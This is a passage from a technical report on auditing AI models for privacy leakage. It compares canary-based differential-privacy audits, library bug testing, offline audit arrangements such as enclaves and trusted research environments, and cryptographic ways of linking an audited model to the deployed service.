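Neither figure shows that the true ε is far below 10, because even a perfect attack on 500 models of each kind could prove an ε of only about 5. The result also depends heavily on the canary. In smaller audits of an image classifier with the same proved limit and shortcuts, a mislabelled photograph gave an ε of 0.47, while a canary designed to differ from the training data along the direction in which that data varies least gave 2.93.

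*UniAud* (Liu and Xiong, 2025) aims to extract more information from a single training run with limited access. The auditor sees only the final model's outputs, including the loss, and may not interfere with the training procedure. The canaries are random vectors with random labels, so a model can fit them only by memorising them. After training, the auditor compares the loss on each canary with a baseline, which is the loss on the same vector with another random label.

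This clearly improved on earlier one-run audits, which Liu and Xiong report gave estimates of about 1.3 with black-box access and 2.2 with white-box access when the proved ε was 4. But their best results come from a network they designed for the audit and trained only on canaries. That tests the training software well but gives no information about the records in a model that people use. For real models, they propose a version that stamps random patterns on some of the training images and adds a separate output layer to memorise them.

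The audit reported an ε of 1.089 where the proved ε was 1, which should rarely happen if everything is correct. This may be chance. It may also be because swapping one label for another replaces a record, and a guarantee of ε for adding or removing a record ensures only 2ε for replacing one. If so, the correct limit for every comparison would be up to twice the proved ε, and the gaps between the audit results and the limits would be wider than they look.

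### How a model can pass an audit

Modi and colleagues also developed a defence that lowers the audited ε without changing the proved ε. During training, it repeatedly discards the records with the largest gradients, up to about 10% of the dataset in their experiments. In the audit with 1,000 models, the audited ε fell from 4.01 to 0.09.

The defence works largely by filtering out the canary, so the auditor learns little about the remaining records. Modi and colleagues therefore also tested the ordinary training images, and found none as exposed as the canary had been without the defence. They acknowledge that the low figures could mean that the model leaks less or that current canaries are too easy to filter out.

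A gradient-space test exposed a weakness that the input-space tests had missed. The auditors planted two groups of canaries, 1,100 in all, whose gradients cancelled each other out. When the defence removed one group, the other influenced the model, and the measured ε for the canaries as a group rose from 4.43 to 27.26. These group figures are not comparable with the limit for a single record. Modi and colleagues could not reproduce the effect by adding records alone, so an ordinary attacker probably could not exploit it. An auditor who wants to know whether a defence is sound, and not just whether known attacks fail, still has good reason to ask for gradient-level access.

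### Bugs in privacy software

A proof of differential privacy gives no guarantee if the software does not follow it. *Privacy in Theory, Bugs in Practice* (Cebere, Erb and colleagues, 2026) looked for such errors in 12 open-source libraries. The paper calls its method grey-box because it inspects the program's intermediate values. The method does not require access to a deployed model, but it does require the source code, which this report classes as outside-the-box access.

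The method runs a program twice, on two small datasets that differ by one record. During the first run, it records the input and output of every call to a function that adds noise. During the second, it returns the recorded outputs instead of generating new ones. Any remaining difference outside those functions means private data has reached a part of the program that should not depend on it. The method also checks whether the inputs to each noise function differ between runs by more than the amount declared in the program.

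Suppose a program counts its records, doubles the count and adds enough noise to hide a change of 1. Adding a fourth record to a dataset of three raises the doubled count from 6 to 8, a change of 2, so the program adds half the noise it needs, and a claimed ε of 1 is really 2. A statistical audit might need thousands of runs to detect this, and it would not show which line of code was wrong.

Cebere and colleagues report 13 privacy violations. Their summary table marks 12 problems: 4 in which the program misjudged how much one record could change a result, 2 in the amount of noise, and 6 in which private data influenced supposedly independent code. At least one of the 12 is not a leak, since an error in SmartNoise SQL made the software overstate the privacy cost. Several of the others were serious:

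- SmartNoise's covariance function trimmed extreme values, then ignored the trimmed data and used the original. A single outlier could change the result by far more than the noise could hide.
- Synthcity, which generates synthetic data, could set the noise to zero under certain settings and release exact values.
- Diffprivlib's linear regression considered only the lower end of a variable's range. For an age between 0 and 100, it could conclude that one person had no effect on a certain term.
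- MOSTLY AI's software sometimes ran two operations on a column and charged the privacy budget for one, so the real ε was twice the reported one.

Opacus, a widely used library for DP-SGD, had a milder problem. It configured training using the exact number of training records, although that number is private under the privacy definition the library relies on. This matters mainly for small datasets. Someone had reported a similar issue more than two years earlier.

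The researchers found no violations in several other libraries, including JAX Privacy, TensorFlow Privacy and the OpenDP functions they tested. Those libraries may still contain errors, because the method catches only errors that the chosen datasets trigger. The faulty libraries may also have more bugs than were counted, because the researchers stopped at the first one they found in each implementation.

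The training code may be more useful than the weights to an auditor checking a claimed ε. Testing the code takes little enough compute to repeat whenever a developer changes it, but does not show that the provider trained the audited model with the same code and settings.

### Is membership inference a real threat?

A better membership test justifies the extra access only if it matters whether a record was in the training data. Jebreel and colleagues regard published attacks on classifiers as weak threats in practice, and they stress that positive results become unreliable when few of the tested records are members.

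On the purchase records, the inverse-Hessian attack flagged 7.52% of members and 0.1% of non-members, so a flag multiplies the odds of membership by about 75. If one in ten of the people an attacker asks about is a member, 89% of the flags are correct, below the 95% that Jebreel and colleagues require. If one in a hundred is a member, 43% are correct. The attacker would also need the weights and every other training record, and someone with that much access would have little need for the attack.

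Suri and colleagues agree that revealing membership is not a serious risk in most situations. They defend the test because it is a proxy for worse kinds of leakage, is easy to measure, and fits the definition of differential privacy. The factor of 75 describes the model and the test, whereas the share of members depends on what the attacker already knows. An employer who knows which clinic treated an employee might start from an even chance that the clinic's model includes that person, and a flag would then be correct 99% of the time. The EDPB's standard protects every person in the data, so an auditor has to consider that case even though most attackers know less.

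Membership scores can also understate the risk, because an audit that reports only an average score could miss the few books from which a language model can reproduce long passages.

The critique is strongest when developers treat a low membership score as a goal in itself. Modi and colleagues tested their defence on images of digits in two colours, with the rarer colour making up only 0.5% of each class. The defence discarded all the images in the rarer colour, and the model became less accurate on that group. A model trained this way would give people with unusual records more privacy but work less well for them.

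### How much access to demand

Casper and colleagues argue that black-box access is not enough for a rigorous audit. Sarah Cen and Rohan Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, treat it as the minimum every auditor should have and ask for a reason before granting more. They argue that black-box access reasonably balances auditors' needs against concerns such as trade secrets and data privacy. They also compare an audit to a hypothesis test, where the claim being tested determines what evidence the auditor needs.

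Cen and Alur's approach suits questions about a service as customers use it. If a regulator wants to know whether users can extract telephone numbers from a chatbot, or whether a new filter has stopped a known leak, the outputs are the right evidence. If the service allows enough queries, demanding the weights would add security risks and delay without answering the question better.

Casper and colleagues' position fits claims about the model itself, such as a provider's claim that its model is anonymous, and any model whose weights anyone can download. In both cases, the auditor can easily give the reason that Cen and Alur ask for, which is that filters can hide what the weights contain, so the two positions lead to the same result.

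Asking first for loss values and a well-matched list of members and non-members may lead to a better audit than asking for full white-box access. An auditor who has the weights but no list of the training records cannot run the inverse-Hessian attack. The provider could supply the loss values and the list without handing over the model.

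## Offline audits in a secure environment

In an offline audit, the auditor tests stored outputs or a copy of the model in a controlled environment instead of querying the live service. In a simple version, the provider keeps the model and gives the auditor loss values and a list of members. The five main arrangements differ mostly in what each side has to reveal to the other.

| Arrangement | What goes in | Who runs the test | What comes out |
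|---|---|---|---|
| Stored predictions | The model's scores for an agreed list of records | The auditor, on its own computers | The auditor's findings |
| On-site work | The auditor, usually without personal devices | The auditor, on the provider's computers | Results that the provider has cleared |
| Remote execution | Code written by the auditor | The provider's server | Results, often after the provider has inspected them |
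| Hardware enclave | The provider's weights and the auditor's test, both encrypted | A protected chip, once both sides approve the code | The results that both sides agreed to release |
| Trusted research environment | Confidential data and a researcher's training code | The researcher and the environment's staff | The trained model, if it passes |

### Stored predictions

In the simplest arrangement, the provider runs the model on a list of records and gives the auditor a file of results. A basic membership test needs only a score for each record and a label showing whether the record was in the training data, so the file doesn't have to contain the records themselves. SACRO-ML, a set of open-source tools for testing models trained on confidential data, supports this arrangement. Some of its attacks need only a file of predicted probabilities, according to PyPI's *SACRO-ML* page.

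This takes few resources and keeps the weights with the provider, but an auditor who cannot read the records cannot check that the non-members resemble the members or apply the Zero-Run correction for differences in content. The auditor also cannot follow up a suspicious score with a new query.

The provider could also change the scores, or pick members that the model barely remembers. In *Exploring the Relevance of Data Privacy-Enhancing Technologies for AI Governance Use Cases*, Bluemke, Collins and colleagues call this the edit problem: the recipient of information cannot tell whether its holder altered it first. If the provider's index of training records is complete, the auditor can prevent biased selection by drawing row numbers from it at random, but this does not stop the provider from changing the scores.

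### Work at the provider's site

Casper and colleagues propose that developers host auditors in secure rooms and give them unrestricted white-box access there. They point to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which employs more than 300 inspectors from about 80 countries to visit nuclear facilities. An auditor on site can run any test described in the previous sections and change the testing plan when a result looks odd.

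OpenMined's *How to audit an AI model owned by someone else (part 1)* describes a stricter version that the US government's Federal Statistical Research Data Centers use for confidential statistics. Researchers with a special sworn status enter without electronic devices, analyse the data on a secure computer and leave without their results. An employee then reviews their code, runs it and sends them the output.

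OpenMined, a nonprofit that develops privacy software, notes in *Privacy-preserving third-party audits on Unreleased Digital Assets with PySyft* that the model owner's policies and resources limit what on-site auditors can do, and that the need to travel limits who can do the audit. Computing power could be the tightest limit on a leakage test, because an auditor who wants to train dozens of reference models on site needs the provider to lend the machines.

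### Code that travels to the data

With remote execution, the auditor stays at home and sends a program. OpenMined's free software for this, PySyft, works roughly as follows.

1. The provider loads the real model, logs or training data onto its own server, and publishes a mock version with the same structure but invented contents.
2. The auditor writes a test and debugs it on the mock version.
3. The provider reads the auditor's code and approves it, rejects it or asks for changes.
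4. The server runs the approved code on the real assets.
5. The provider sends the auditor the result.

The best-known use of PySyft came from the Christchurch Call, an alliance of governments and technology companies formed after a terrorist killed 51 people at two New Zealand mosques in 2019. In a project that ended in November 2023, four external researchers queried logs of how users interacted with the recommendation systems of LinkedIn and the video platform Dailymotion. PySyft added noise to the results to give differential privacy, and each platform set a privacy budget, a cap on the total ε of all the answers. Beers and Toner report that the researchers found Dailymotion's algorithm did not disproportionately promote highly suggestive videos.

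That project examined a recommender's behavior rather than privacy leaks from a model. A later project came closer to a privacy audit because it involved searching private training data. In OpenMined's *Third-party evaluation to identify risks in LLMs’ training data*, an outside evaluator searched more than 200,000 documents held by the research group EleutherAI for mentions of three common biological agents, which stood in for dangerous pathogens. EleutherAI inspected the results and released only a summary.

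The search for the bacterium *Bacillus subtilis* found 79% of the relevant documents, and 79% of its results were relevant. The search for RSV, a respiratory virus, found 60% of the relevant documents, but only 11% of its results were relevant. The team could calculate these figures because it already knew which documents were relevant. In a real audit, an evaluator with only a summary would not have known that about nine in ten RSV results were irrelevant. OpenMined therefore advises evaluators to measure a test's accuracy before they send it. A privacy auditor could do this on an open model with public training data.

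The project did not resolve how an auditor can confirm that the provider ran the right code on the right data. The provider owns the server, so the auditor has to trust the result.

### Hardware enclaves

A hardware enclave is a processor, or part of one, that keeps its work secret even from the computer's owner. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) explains the two features that make it useful for audits. The chip encrypts everything the enclave holds in memory, so the cloud company running the machine cannot read it. The chip also issues an attestation, a signed fingerprint of the software inside the enclave. The signing key is derived from secrets that the manufacturer burned into the chip, and the manufacturer publishes certificates that let anyone check the signature. The provider and the auditor each check that the fingerprint matches the software they approved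 before the provider sends in the weights and the auditor sends in the test.

The first trial of this method between a government body and an AI company took place in 2024. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, describes how Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute (then the AI Safety Institute) used PySyft with an Nvidia H100 enclave. In place of their secrets, the two sides used an old public language model, GPT-2, and five rows from a public set of biology questions. The whole process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds. Moving the files and running the test took 1 minute and 11 seconds, and people spent the rest of the time agreeing on and approving the computation.

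In August 2026, Google DeepMind announced the first such tests with real secrets on both sides in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026). The audit institute AVERI tested Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite with unreleased prompts from MLCommons, an industry benchmarking group. Singapore's AI Safety Institute used its own private prompts to try to elicit harmful content. The evaluators could not see the weights, and according to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, Google could not see the prompts or the responses.

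Both tests measured harmful behaviour rather than leakage. But an enclave could also help a hospital that suspects a provider of training on its patient files. The hospital could submit its files and the provider its model without either seeing what the other submitted, which no other arrangement allows. The hospital would still need comparable files that were certainly not in the training data.

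*Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that an evaluation's independence is difficult to trust if the evaluators lack privacy. In a leakage audit, a provider that knew which passages the auditor would try to extract could add a filter for those passages and leave the rest of the model unchanged.

The Google pilot also shows how much trust an enclave still requires. Trask and colleagues say that the protection holds unless the cloud company and the chip manufacturer collude. In the pilot, Google was both the cloud company and the model's owner, and its own service signed and verified the attestation. AVERI also knowingly accepted that the evaluators could not inspect all the code, since Gemini depends on proprietary components that would have been too much work to replace.

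The intended solution is to let each side hide parts of its code while software checks that the hidden parts call only approved functions, none of which can send data out. The pilot did not implement this. It also used a single GPU, and the largest models need many.

An enclave can also support tests on a model's internals. Tinfoil (2026), a company that sells enclave services, describes a system by the think tank Pour Demain that lets auditors record activations and compute input gradients without receiving the weights. Pour Demain measured an overhead of 33% to 38%. Input gradients show how the loss changes with the input. The inverse-Hessian attack needs gradients with respect to the weights, so privacy auditors would need an extended version of the system.

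The overhead is much smaller for ordinary queries. Trask and colleagues put it below 5% on the H100, and *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) found that, after some software fixes, newer chips run models almost as fast with the protection as without it. Most of the effort in an enclave audit now goes into legal agreements and code review.

### Checking a model before it leaves

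Routine leakage testing is more common in trusted research environments (TREs), which are secure computing systems where approved researchers can analyse confidential data, such as health records, but cannot take it away. Staff check every table and graph before it leaves, and researchers increasingly ask to export trained models too. *Machine learning models, trusted research environments and UK health data* warns that such a model can carry personal data out by accident, or because a malicious researcher hid it there.

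Smith, Preen and colleagues designed SACRO-ML for these checks and describe it in *Safe machine learning model release from Trusted Research Environments* (2022). One part of it warns researchers about risky settings before they train. For example, a decision tree sorts people into smaller and smaller groups, and a common default setting allows a group of one. The TRE sets its own limits in a file that researchers cannot edit. The other part attacks the finished model in three ways.

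- **LiRA** compares the model's loss on each record with the losses of reference models.
- **The worst-case membership attack** trains a classifier to separate members from non-members by the model's outputs. It learns from the true lists, which a real attacker would rarely have.
- **The attribute attack** hides one field of a record and tries every possible value. If one value makes the model clearly most confident, the attack guesses that value, and otherwise it answers "don't know".

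The attribute attack runs on both training and test records. Suppose it correctly completes 12% of the training records and 8% of the test records. The ratio is 1.5, and any ratio above 1 counts as leakage. This comparison excludes what the model reveals about people in general, which Jayaraman and Evans found accounts for much of the apparent success of such attacks.

A TRE cannot withdraw a model after releasing it, so its staff need to allow for future attacks. The worst-case attack can underestimate the risk, although Smith and colleagues describe it as an upper bound. It uses only the model's outputs and does not adjust for how difficult each record is, so LiRA may identify people whom it misses. Both attacks could also miss data that a malicious researcher had hidden in the last digits of the weights, because neither examines the weights.

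Because LiRA needs so many reference models, Preen and Smith (2025), in *A hierarchical approach for assessing the vulnerability of tree-based classification models*, looked for checks that take little compute and could be run first. One check counts how many other training records get the same output as a given record, because a record that shares its output with very few others stands out. Models that failed a combination of such checks were usually vulnerable to LiRA, but many vulnerable models passed. Staff can therefore use the checks to refuse a model, but not to declare it safe.

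Preen and Smith (2026), in *Predicting Privacy Leakage from Weight Spectral Density*, tried a check that requires only the weights. For each layer, they computed the stable rank, which is the sum of the squared singular values of the weight matrix divided by the largest squared singular value. A high stable rank means the layer spreads its information over many directions, which may leave more room for memorisation. Across simple networks trained on images and tabular data, stable rank predicted LiRA's overall success better than the gap between training and test accuracy did. Stable rank might therefore help staff decide which models to test first, but this result has not yet been shown for the much larger networks behind chatbots.

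Some TREs already base decisions on these tools. Under the Eastern England Secure Data Environment's *Eastern England SDE Researcher Model Disclosure Control SOP* (2026), researchers document how they trained a model, and staff use the SACRO-ML results to decide whether to release it, send it back for changes or refuse it. Others are more cautious. UK LLC, which holds linked data from long-running British population studies, does not allow any AI model to leave under its May 2026 policy.

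Checks also take time. *Disclosure control of AI/ML models*, guidance from the Scottish health-data service HIC, tells researchers to expect delays because several teams have to assess each request. In *How to safely RELEASE-AI models*, Crespi-Boixader, Li and colleagues (2026) propose sorting projects into tiers by how likely an attack is and how much harm a leak would do. Staff could then keep the most demanding tests for the models that need them.

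### How the arrangements compare

There seem to be no side-by-side measurements of the risks, so the ratings in this table are judgements.

| Arrangement | Leakage tests possible | Risk to weights | Risk to training records | Risk that the provider learns the test | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stored predictions | Membership tests on a fixed list | Very low | Low if the file has only scores and membership marks | Certain, since the provider runs the records | Low |
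| On-site work | All, if the provider supplies the computing power | Moderate | Moderate, since auditors may read the records | High | High: travel, vetting and supervision |
| Remote execution | Any that the provider approves | Low if results are small | Low to moderate, depending on the review | High, since the provider reads the code | Moderate: mostly code review |
| Hardware enclave | Any that both sides approve; tests on internals are harder to set up | Low unless the hardware or software has a flaw | Low, on the same condition | Low | Moderate to high: mostly legal and engineering work |
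| Trusted research environment | All, but current tools mainly cover classifiers | None during the test; after release, the recipient has them | Low during the test; after release, whatever the test missed | High, since the tools are public | Moderate to high: reference models and staff time |

A provider that knows how its model will be tested can prepare for a short list of extraction prompts, but it cannot easily prepare for a membership test on several thousand members drawn at random from its whole dataset. In a TRE, a researcher who knows the tests could adjust a model until it passes, much as the defence by Modi and colleagues lowered the audited ε by filtering out the canary.

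For a first audit of a commercial language model, stored predictions are probably the best choice if the auditor chooses the sample and can read at least some of the records under supervision. An enclave is worth the extra effort when the auditor's own records are confidential or when the provider has a strong reason to cheat.

### What offline work does to the quality of a test

An auditor who works offline avoids most of the problems of testing a live service, such as rate limits, filters and changes to the model during a test. The auditor can also use the provider's records to determine which documents were in the training data, instead of guessing.

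However, an offline audit tests the model without the system around it, so it cannot show whether the live service's filters work unless the provider includes them in the auditor's copy. It also does not establish that the copy is the model customers use.

Protecting the output can also make the audit's result less precise. Suppose an auditor tests 10,000 members and 10,000 non-members, and the test flags 1,000 members and 10 non-members. The false-positive rate is 0.1%, which makes the flags very reliable. If the provider's software releases each count with differential privacy at ε = 0.1, the standard method adds noise with a standard deviation of about 14. The count of members would hardly change, but the count of non-members could easily come out as 0 or 25, so the auditor couldn't tell an almost perfect set of flags from a considerably worse one.

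Noise that is harmless in statistics about millions of video views can therefore ruin a leakage test, which depends on rare events. Setting ε = 1 reduces the standard deviation of the noise to 1.4. Using 100,000 non-members also helps, because the expected count rises to 100 while the noise stays the same. The auditor and the provider should agree on both the noise level and the sample size before the test.

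Review by the provider can harm an audit more than noise does, because a provider that sees the results first can hold back the bad ones. In the enclave procedure, both sides approve the code and decide who receives the result before the code runs. The provider can still refuse the test, but only before it sees the result. Remote execution could follow the same rule if the contract required the provider to release any result in the agreed format.

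Some restrictions on output are necessary because a list of members can reveal people's diagnoses even if the model does not leak. A list of individual scores can do the same if the scores separate members from non-members well. Both lists should therefore stay in the secure environment, and only totals should leave it. To be useful under the EDPB's standard for anonymity, the totals need to include the number of people the test identified almost with certainty, not just an average.

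### Do auditors widen the attack surface?

Giving auditors access to a model adds people who could steal it and connections that hackers could exploit. Casper and colleagues argue that, with the right safeguards, auditors need not be a greater risk than a developer's own employees, and that employees may be the greater risk because competitors regularly recruit them. This is reasonable for a company with thousands of staff and a handful of auditors. But an audit firm may work for several competing providers, and its staff could carry knowledge from one to another without copying any files.

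Casper and colleagues suggest copying the legal safeguards that financial auditing uses against leaks: confidentiality clauses, training in handling sensitive material, and laws against conflicts of interest. These safeguards deter leaks but cannot undo one that has happened. Casper and colleagues also doubt that developers could make visiting auditors follow security rules as reliably as employees do unless the law supported those rules.

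Technical safeguards prevent some leaks but have gaps. Researchers have broken earlier generations of enclaves by observing side effects of a chip's work or by inducing faults in it. Trask and colleagues warn in their account of the 2024 trial that the timing of messages between chips in a large cluster could also reveal information about a model. If a chip's secrets leaked, or the manufacturer mishandled its certification keys, an attestation would prove nothing.

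Restricting access to a model's weights does not always protect them. According to Casper and colleagues, a small subset of the weights is unlikely to help a thief, but the products of weights and activations may allow someone to reconstruct the weights. They therefore suggest letting a developer object to a specific request and having a third party decide.

Limiting the size of the output is a simpler way to protect the weights. A membership test on 20,000 records returns about 80 kilobytes of scores. A model with 8 billion parameters takes up about 16 gigabytes, so a dishonest auditor who disguised pieces of the weights as scores would need about 200,000 such audits to copy the model. The same limit hardly protects the training data, because 80 kilobytes can hold about 40 medical notes of 500 tokens each. Someone other than the auditor therefore has to read the code before it runs, even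 when the output is small.

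## Linking the audited copy to the service people use

An offline audit covers one set of weights. Customers use a service that combines the weights with filters, hidden instructions and retrieved documents, and the provider can replace any of these at any time.

The audited copy can leak more than the service, for example when the service's filter hides telephone numbers that the weights contain. It can also leak less, because a customer who saved the model's scores on someone's record before and after an update may be able to tell that the update added the record, even if a test of the newer version alone finds nothing. *Sequential Membership Inference Attacks* (Michel, Basu and Kaufmann, 2026) analyses this second case.

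The service may also run a different model from the one the provider names. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) cites an earlier finding that a third of the audited services offering Llama, Meta's family of open models, deviated from the reference weights. There are five main ways to link an audited copy to a service.

| Link | What it proves | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Hash of the weights | Two files are identical | Which file the server loads |
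| Signed statement | The provider claimed that a certain version gave an answer | Whether the claim is true |
| Hardware attestation | A protected chip loaded the specified weights and software | Flaws in the chip, and anything outside it |
| Zero-knowledge proof | The committed weights produced an answer | Parts of the service outside the proved calculation |
| Spot check | Live outputs resemble the copy's on the tested prompts | Other prompts and other times |

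### Hashes and signed statements

A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any size into a short string, 64 characters long for the common SHA-256 function. Changing one bit of the file gives a completely different string, and nobody knows a practical way to make two files with the same string. The auditor hashes the weights before testing them and prints the string in the report. Anyone who later obtains a file of weights can hash it and compare the result with the printed string. The provider can safely publish the string because it reveals practically nothing about the weights.

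The auditor should also hash the other files that shape the output, such as the hidden instructions and the filter settings. A hash mismatch can be harmless, since many providers compress the weights by storing each number less precisely, which changes the hash. *Attestable Audits* (2025) proposes compressing the model inside an enclave, which then signs a record that the compressed version came from the original. The auditor tests the compressed version, and the provider can serve the original. Testing the compressed version may be good enough for benchmark scores, but compression could make the model reproduce memorised details less accurately, so a leakage test should use the version customers use.

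In a signed statement, or receipt, the provider signs a hash of the request, a hash of the answer and the model's version, and the customer checks the signature with the provider's public key. *AEX* (2026) proposes a format that links the request to the output and records any changes trusted intermediaries made on the way. It presents this as a narrower but more realistic claim than proving which model ran. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) objects that a receipt is only a statement by the party suspected of cheating. A receipt still has legal value because the provider cannot deny having made the claim if evidence of a different model emerges later.

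### Attestation of the live service

An enclave can run both the public service and an audit. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) describes how a public agency could prove which system it used to assess applications.

1. When the enclave starts, the processor hashes the software, the weights, the prompt template and the security settings.
2. The processor signs the combined hash, together with the time and a one-time number that stops anyone from reusing an old report.
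3. An independent verifier compares the hashes with a list of approved ones, which the agency signed and put in a public log when it adopted its policy.

The log prevents the agency from changing the approved configuration after the fact. *Attestable Audits* links the deployed model to the audit result. The enclave that runs the audit signs a record of the model's hash and the audit result. The enclave that runs the service checks its model's hash against that record and stops if the hashes differ. Each user can then get evidence that links the model, the audit result, the prompt and the response. If the weights arrive separately from the attested software, the software can contain the expected hashes and check the weight files against them before loading, as in *Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI* (2026).

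This is probably the best link available now for a closed model, because it can cover filters and instructions as well as weights and hardly slows the service. Song objects that it does not extend to some AI chips, such as TPUs and Trainium. Hashes taken at start-up also don't cover documents the service retrieves later. A provider could run one attested server for people who check and a different server for everyone else, so customers' software has to verify the attestation on every connection.

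### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement is true without revealing the data behind it. Unlike attestation, it does not require trust in a chip maker. Using one for an AI service takes four steps.

1. The provider publishes a commitment to the weights. This works like a hash with random data mixed in, so it hides the weights but prevents the provider from swapping them later.
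2. The provider runs the model on a request and records the intermediate values.
3. From these values, the provider computes a proof that the committed weights turn this request into this answer.
4. The customer checks the proof against the commitment.

Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) introduced FlashProve, a system of this kind, in November. Solberg's *Sable* (2026) compares it with a rival system. FlashProve can handle a compressed version of Llama 4 Maverick, which has about 400 billion parameters, and its proofs are about 19 MB per request. By default, each proof checks only one token, and FlashProve does not check how the service makes random choices between tokens. According to Song, computing a proof takes 71 to 93 times as long as processing the same text normally.

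Solberg's own system, Sable, proves every token of a reply. For a 32-billion-parameter model, a proof covering 4,096 tokens took 92.5 seconds on one GPU and cost 6.4 cents. But Sable's proofs are not zero-knowledge, and Solberg estimates that about 20,000 of them would reveal a closed model's weights, so Sable is currently suitable only for open models.

The drawback of both systems for privacy audits is that they prove the output of a modified model, which calculates in whole numbers because ordinary rounding gives slightly different results on different machines. Sable's modified model agreed with the original on the most likely next token at only 86.3% of positions. A leakage test of the original would not reliably show what the modified model leaks, so the auditor would have to test the modified model and the provider would have to serve it.

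Song's design instead checks random samples of the original calculation and allows for rounding. The commitment also covers hidden instructions and number formats. But at the default settings, a provider could cheat on just under half of the computation without being caught. Lowering this to a tenth would take about 6.6 times as much proving. The first version also excludes token probabilities and separate filter models, both of which matter to a privacy auditor.

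### Spot checks on live outputs

In a spot check, the auditor sends the same prompts many times to the service and to the copy, then tests statistically whether the two sets of answers could come from the same model. *One Token Is Enough* identifies models from single-token answers, which works because models have characteristic favourites when asked to choose at random. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) compares services against open-weight models, and its test can detect a provider that answers some requests with a heavily compressed version of the model.

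*Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) found that a provider can make such tests much weaker by sending a random share of requests to a different model. If one request in ten goes to a cheaper model, the average difference is a tenth of what full substitution would produce, and the auditor needs roughly 100 times as many samples to detect it. Token probabilities give a much stronger signal, but the study found that even these were not accurate enough to establish whether the provider had substituted a model.

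Ordinary prompts are also a poor test of whether leakage has changed. Further training on a few thousand patient notes might hardly affect a model's answers to general questions, yet make it leak those notes. The auditor should therefore reuse some records from the offline test. If the service returns suitable token probabilities, the auditor can check whether the loss on each record is close to the copy's. If the service returns only text, the auditor can only check whether it also outputs passages extracted from the copy, and a filter may block them.

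### Arc, an early system of receipts

*Holding Secrets Accountable* (Lycklama, Viand and colleagues, 2024) presents Arc, a protocol that links training data, model and predictions. Arc builds on secure multi-party computation, which lets several organisations calculate with their combined data without showing it to one another, so banks could use it to train a credit model together.

After training, Arc produces a short cryptographic receipt that ties the model to its training data. When a client gets a prediction, Arc adds the client's input and the result to the receipt. The client can request an audit long afterwards, and the data owners and model owner must supply inputs that match the receipt. If someone disrupts the audit, the other participants can identify who did it. Lycklama and colleagues report that their method of checking inputs was up to 10,000 times faster than the alternatives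 they tested and used up to a million times less data.

Arc requires at least one honest participant in each secure computation. This assumption is reasonable for a group of banks, but less so for a single AI company that trains and runs its own model.

### What a certificate should guarantee

A perfect link shows that the service uses the audited model, but not that the audit predicts how the model will behave. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues, July 2026) reports that a model can pass a cryptographically sound audit and still behave very differently in use. It proposes four security requirements for certificates.

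- **Completeness:** an honest provider whose model has the required property passes, except with a small known probability.
- **Binding:** the provider cannot change the model or the training data after committing to them.
- **Zero knowledge:** the audit reveals nothing about the model except that it has the property.
- **Relaxed knowledge soundness:** a model that clearly lacks the property on the whole population of cases, not just on the audit data, fails with high probability.

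The last requirement is "relaxed" because a finite sample cannot separate a model just inside the limit from one just outside it.

Luck and colleagues prove that a simple sequence of steps can meet all four requirements. The provider first commits to the model, the auditor then draws fresh test cases at random, and the provider proves the model's result on them in zero knowledge. Public test sets and old ones whose contents the provider has learned are unsuitable.

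They also calculate how many cases an accuracy audit needs. Suppose the standard allows 5% errors, and the auditor tests 10,000 cases and accepts a measured error of up to 7%. A model that meets the standard then has at most a 0.1% chance of failing, and a model with a true error above 9% has at most a 0.1% chance of passing. Lowering that 9% to 7% takes 40,000 cases.

### Hiding the auditor's questions

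A provider that answers the auditor's questions directly, without a proof, can falsify some of the answers. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues, August 2026) shows that in a fairness audit of 400 people in two equal groups, a provider can hide a gap of one percentage point by changing two answers. The paper's protocol makes this harder by hiding from the provider which questions count toward the result.

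1. The auditor and the provider agree on a list of questions much longer than the audit needs.
2. The provider answers all of them and sends the auditor a cryptographic digest, which fixes the answers without revealing them.
3. The auditor picks questions at random and fetches only those answers through private information retrieval. The auditor sends an encrypted request, and the provider's server combines it with the whole database, so the provider cannot tell which answer the auditor received.
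4. The auditor calculates the result and compares a few answers with ones already known, for example from the public service.

The provider now has to falsify answers throughout the list, so one of the known answers is more likely to reveal the fraud. For a model trained on COMPAS, a dataset about criminal reoffending, hiding half the gap between racial groups took 156 false answers instead of 39. With 50 known answers, the calculated chance of detection rose from 68% to 90%. The protocol helped much less on a hate-speech dataset, where the smaller group made up only 8% of the list and the chance of detection rose from 1.5% to 2.8%.

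The retrieval itself takes little time or traffic. Fetching an answer from a 128-kilobyte database, enough for about a million yes-or-no answers, takes about a millisecond and 8 kilobytes of traffic. With an 8-gigabyte database, it takes 3.6 seconds and 2.4 megabytes. These figures exclude the preparation, which includes running the model on the whole list.

### What certifying leakage would need

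Godinot and colleagues demonstrate their protocol only for fairness in yes-or-no classifiers, and Luck and colleagues work out theirs for accuracy and fairness. Leakage is harder to certify, partly because a random sample gives good estimates of averages but little information about rare cases. If an attack identifies none of 10,000 randomly chosen members, the auditor can be 95% confident that it would identify fewer than about 3 in 10,000. In a dataset covering 100 million people, the attack could still identify up to about 30,000.

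Even a certificate that covered only one attack and one sample would need three things.

The provider would have to commit to the weights and the full list of training records before the auditor draws a sample of members. The auditor would also need comparable non-members.

Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *zkLLMPoT*, designed a protocol in which the provider commits to the weights before the auditor chooses the texts, then proves the model's loss on each sampled record. For a model with 13 billion parameters and a text of 512 tokens, a proof takes 131 seconds, counting only the operations they measured. At that rate, 20,000 records would take 30 days if proved one after another. Private retrieval would be faster but could not replace the proofs, because a provider that knows which records are members could falsify every member's loss.

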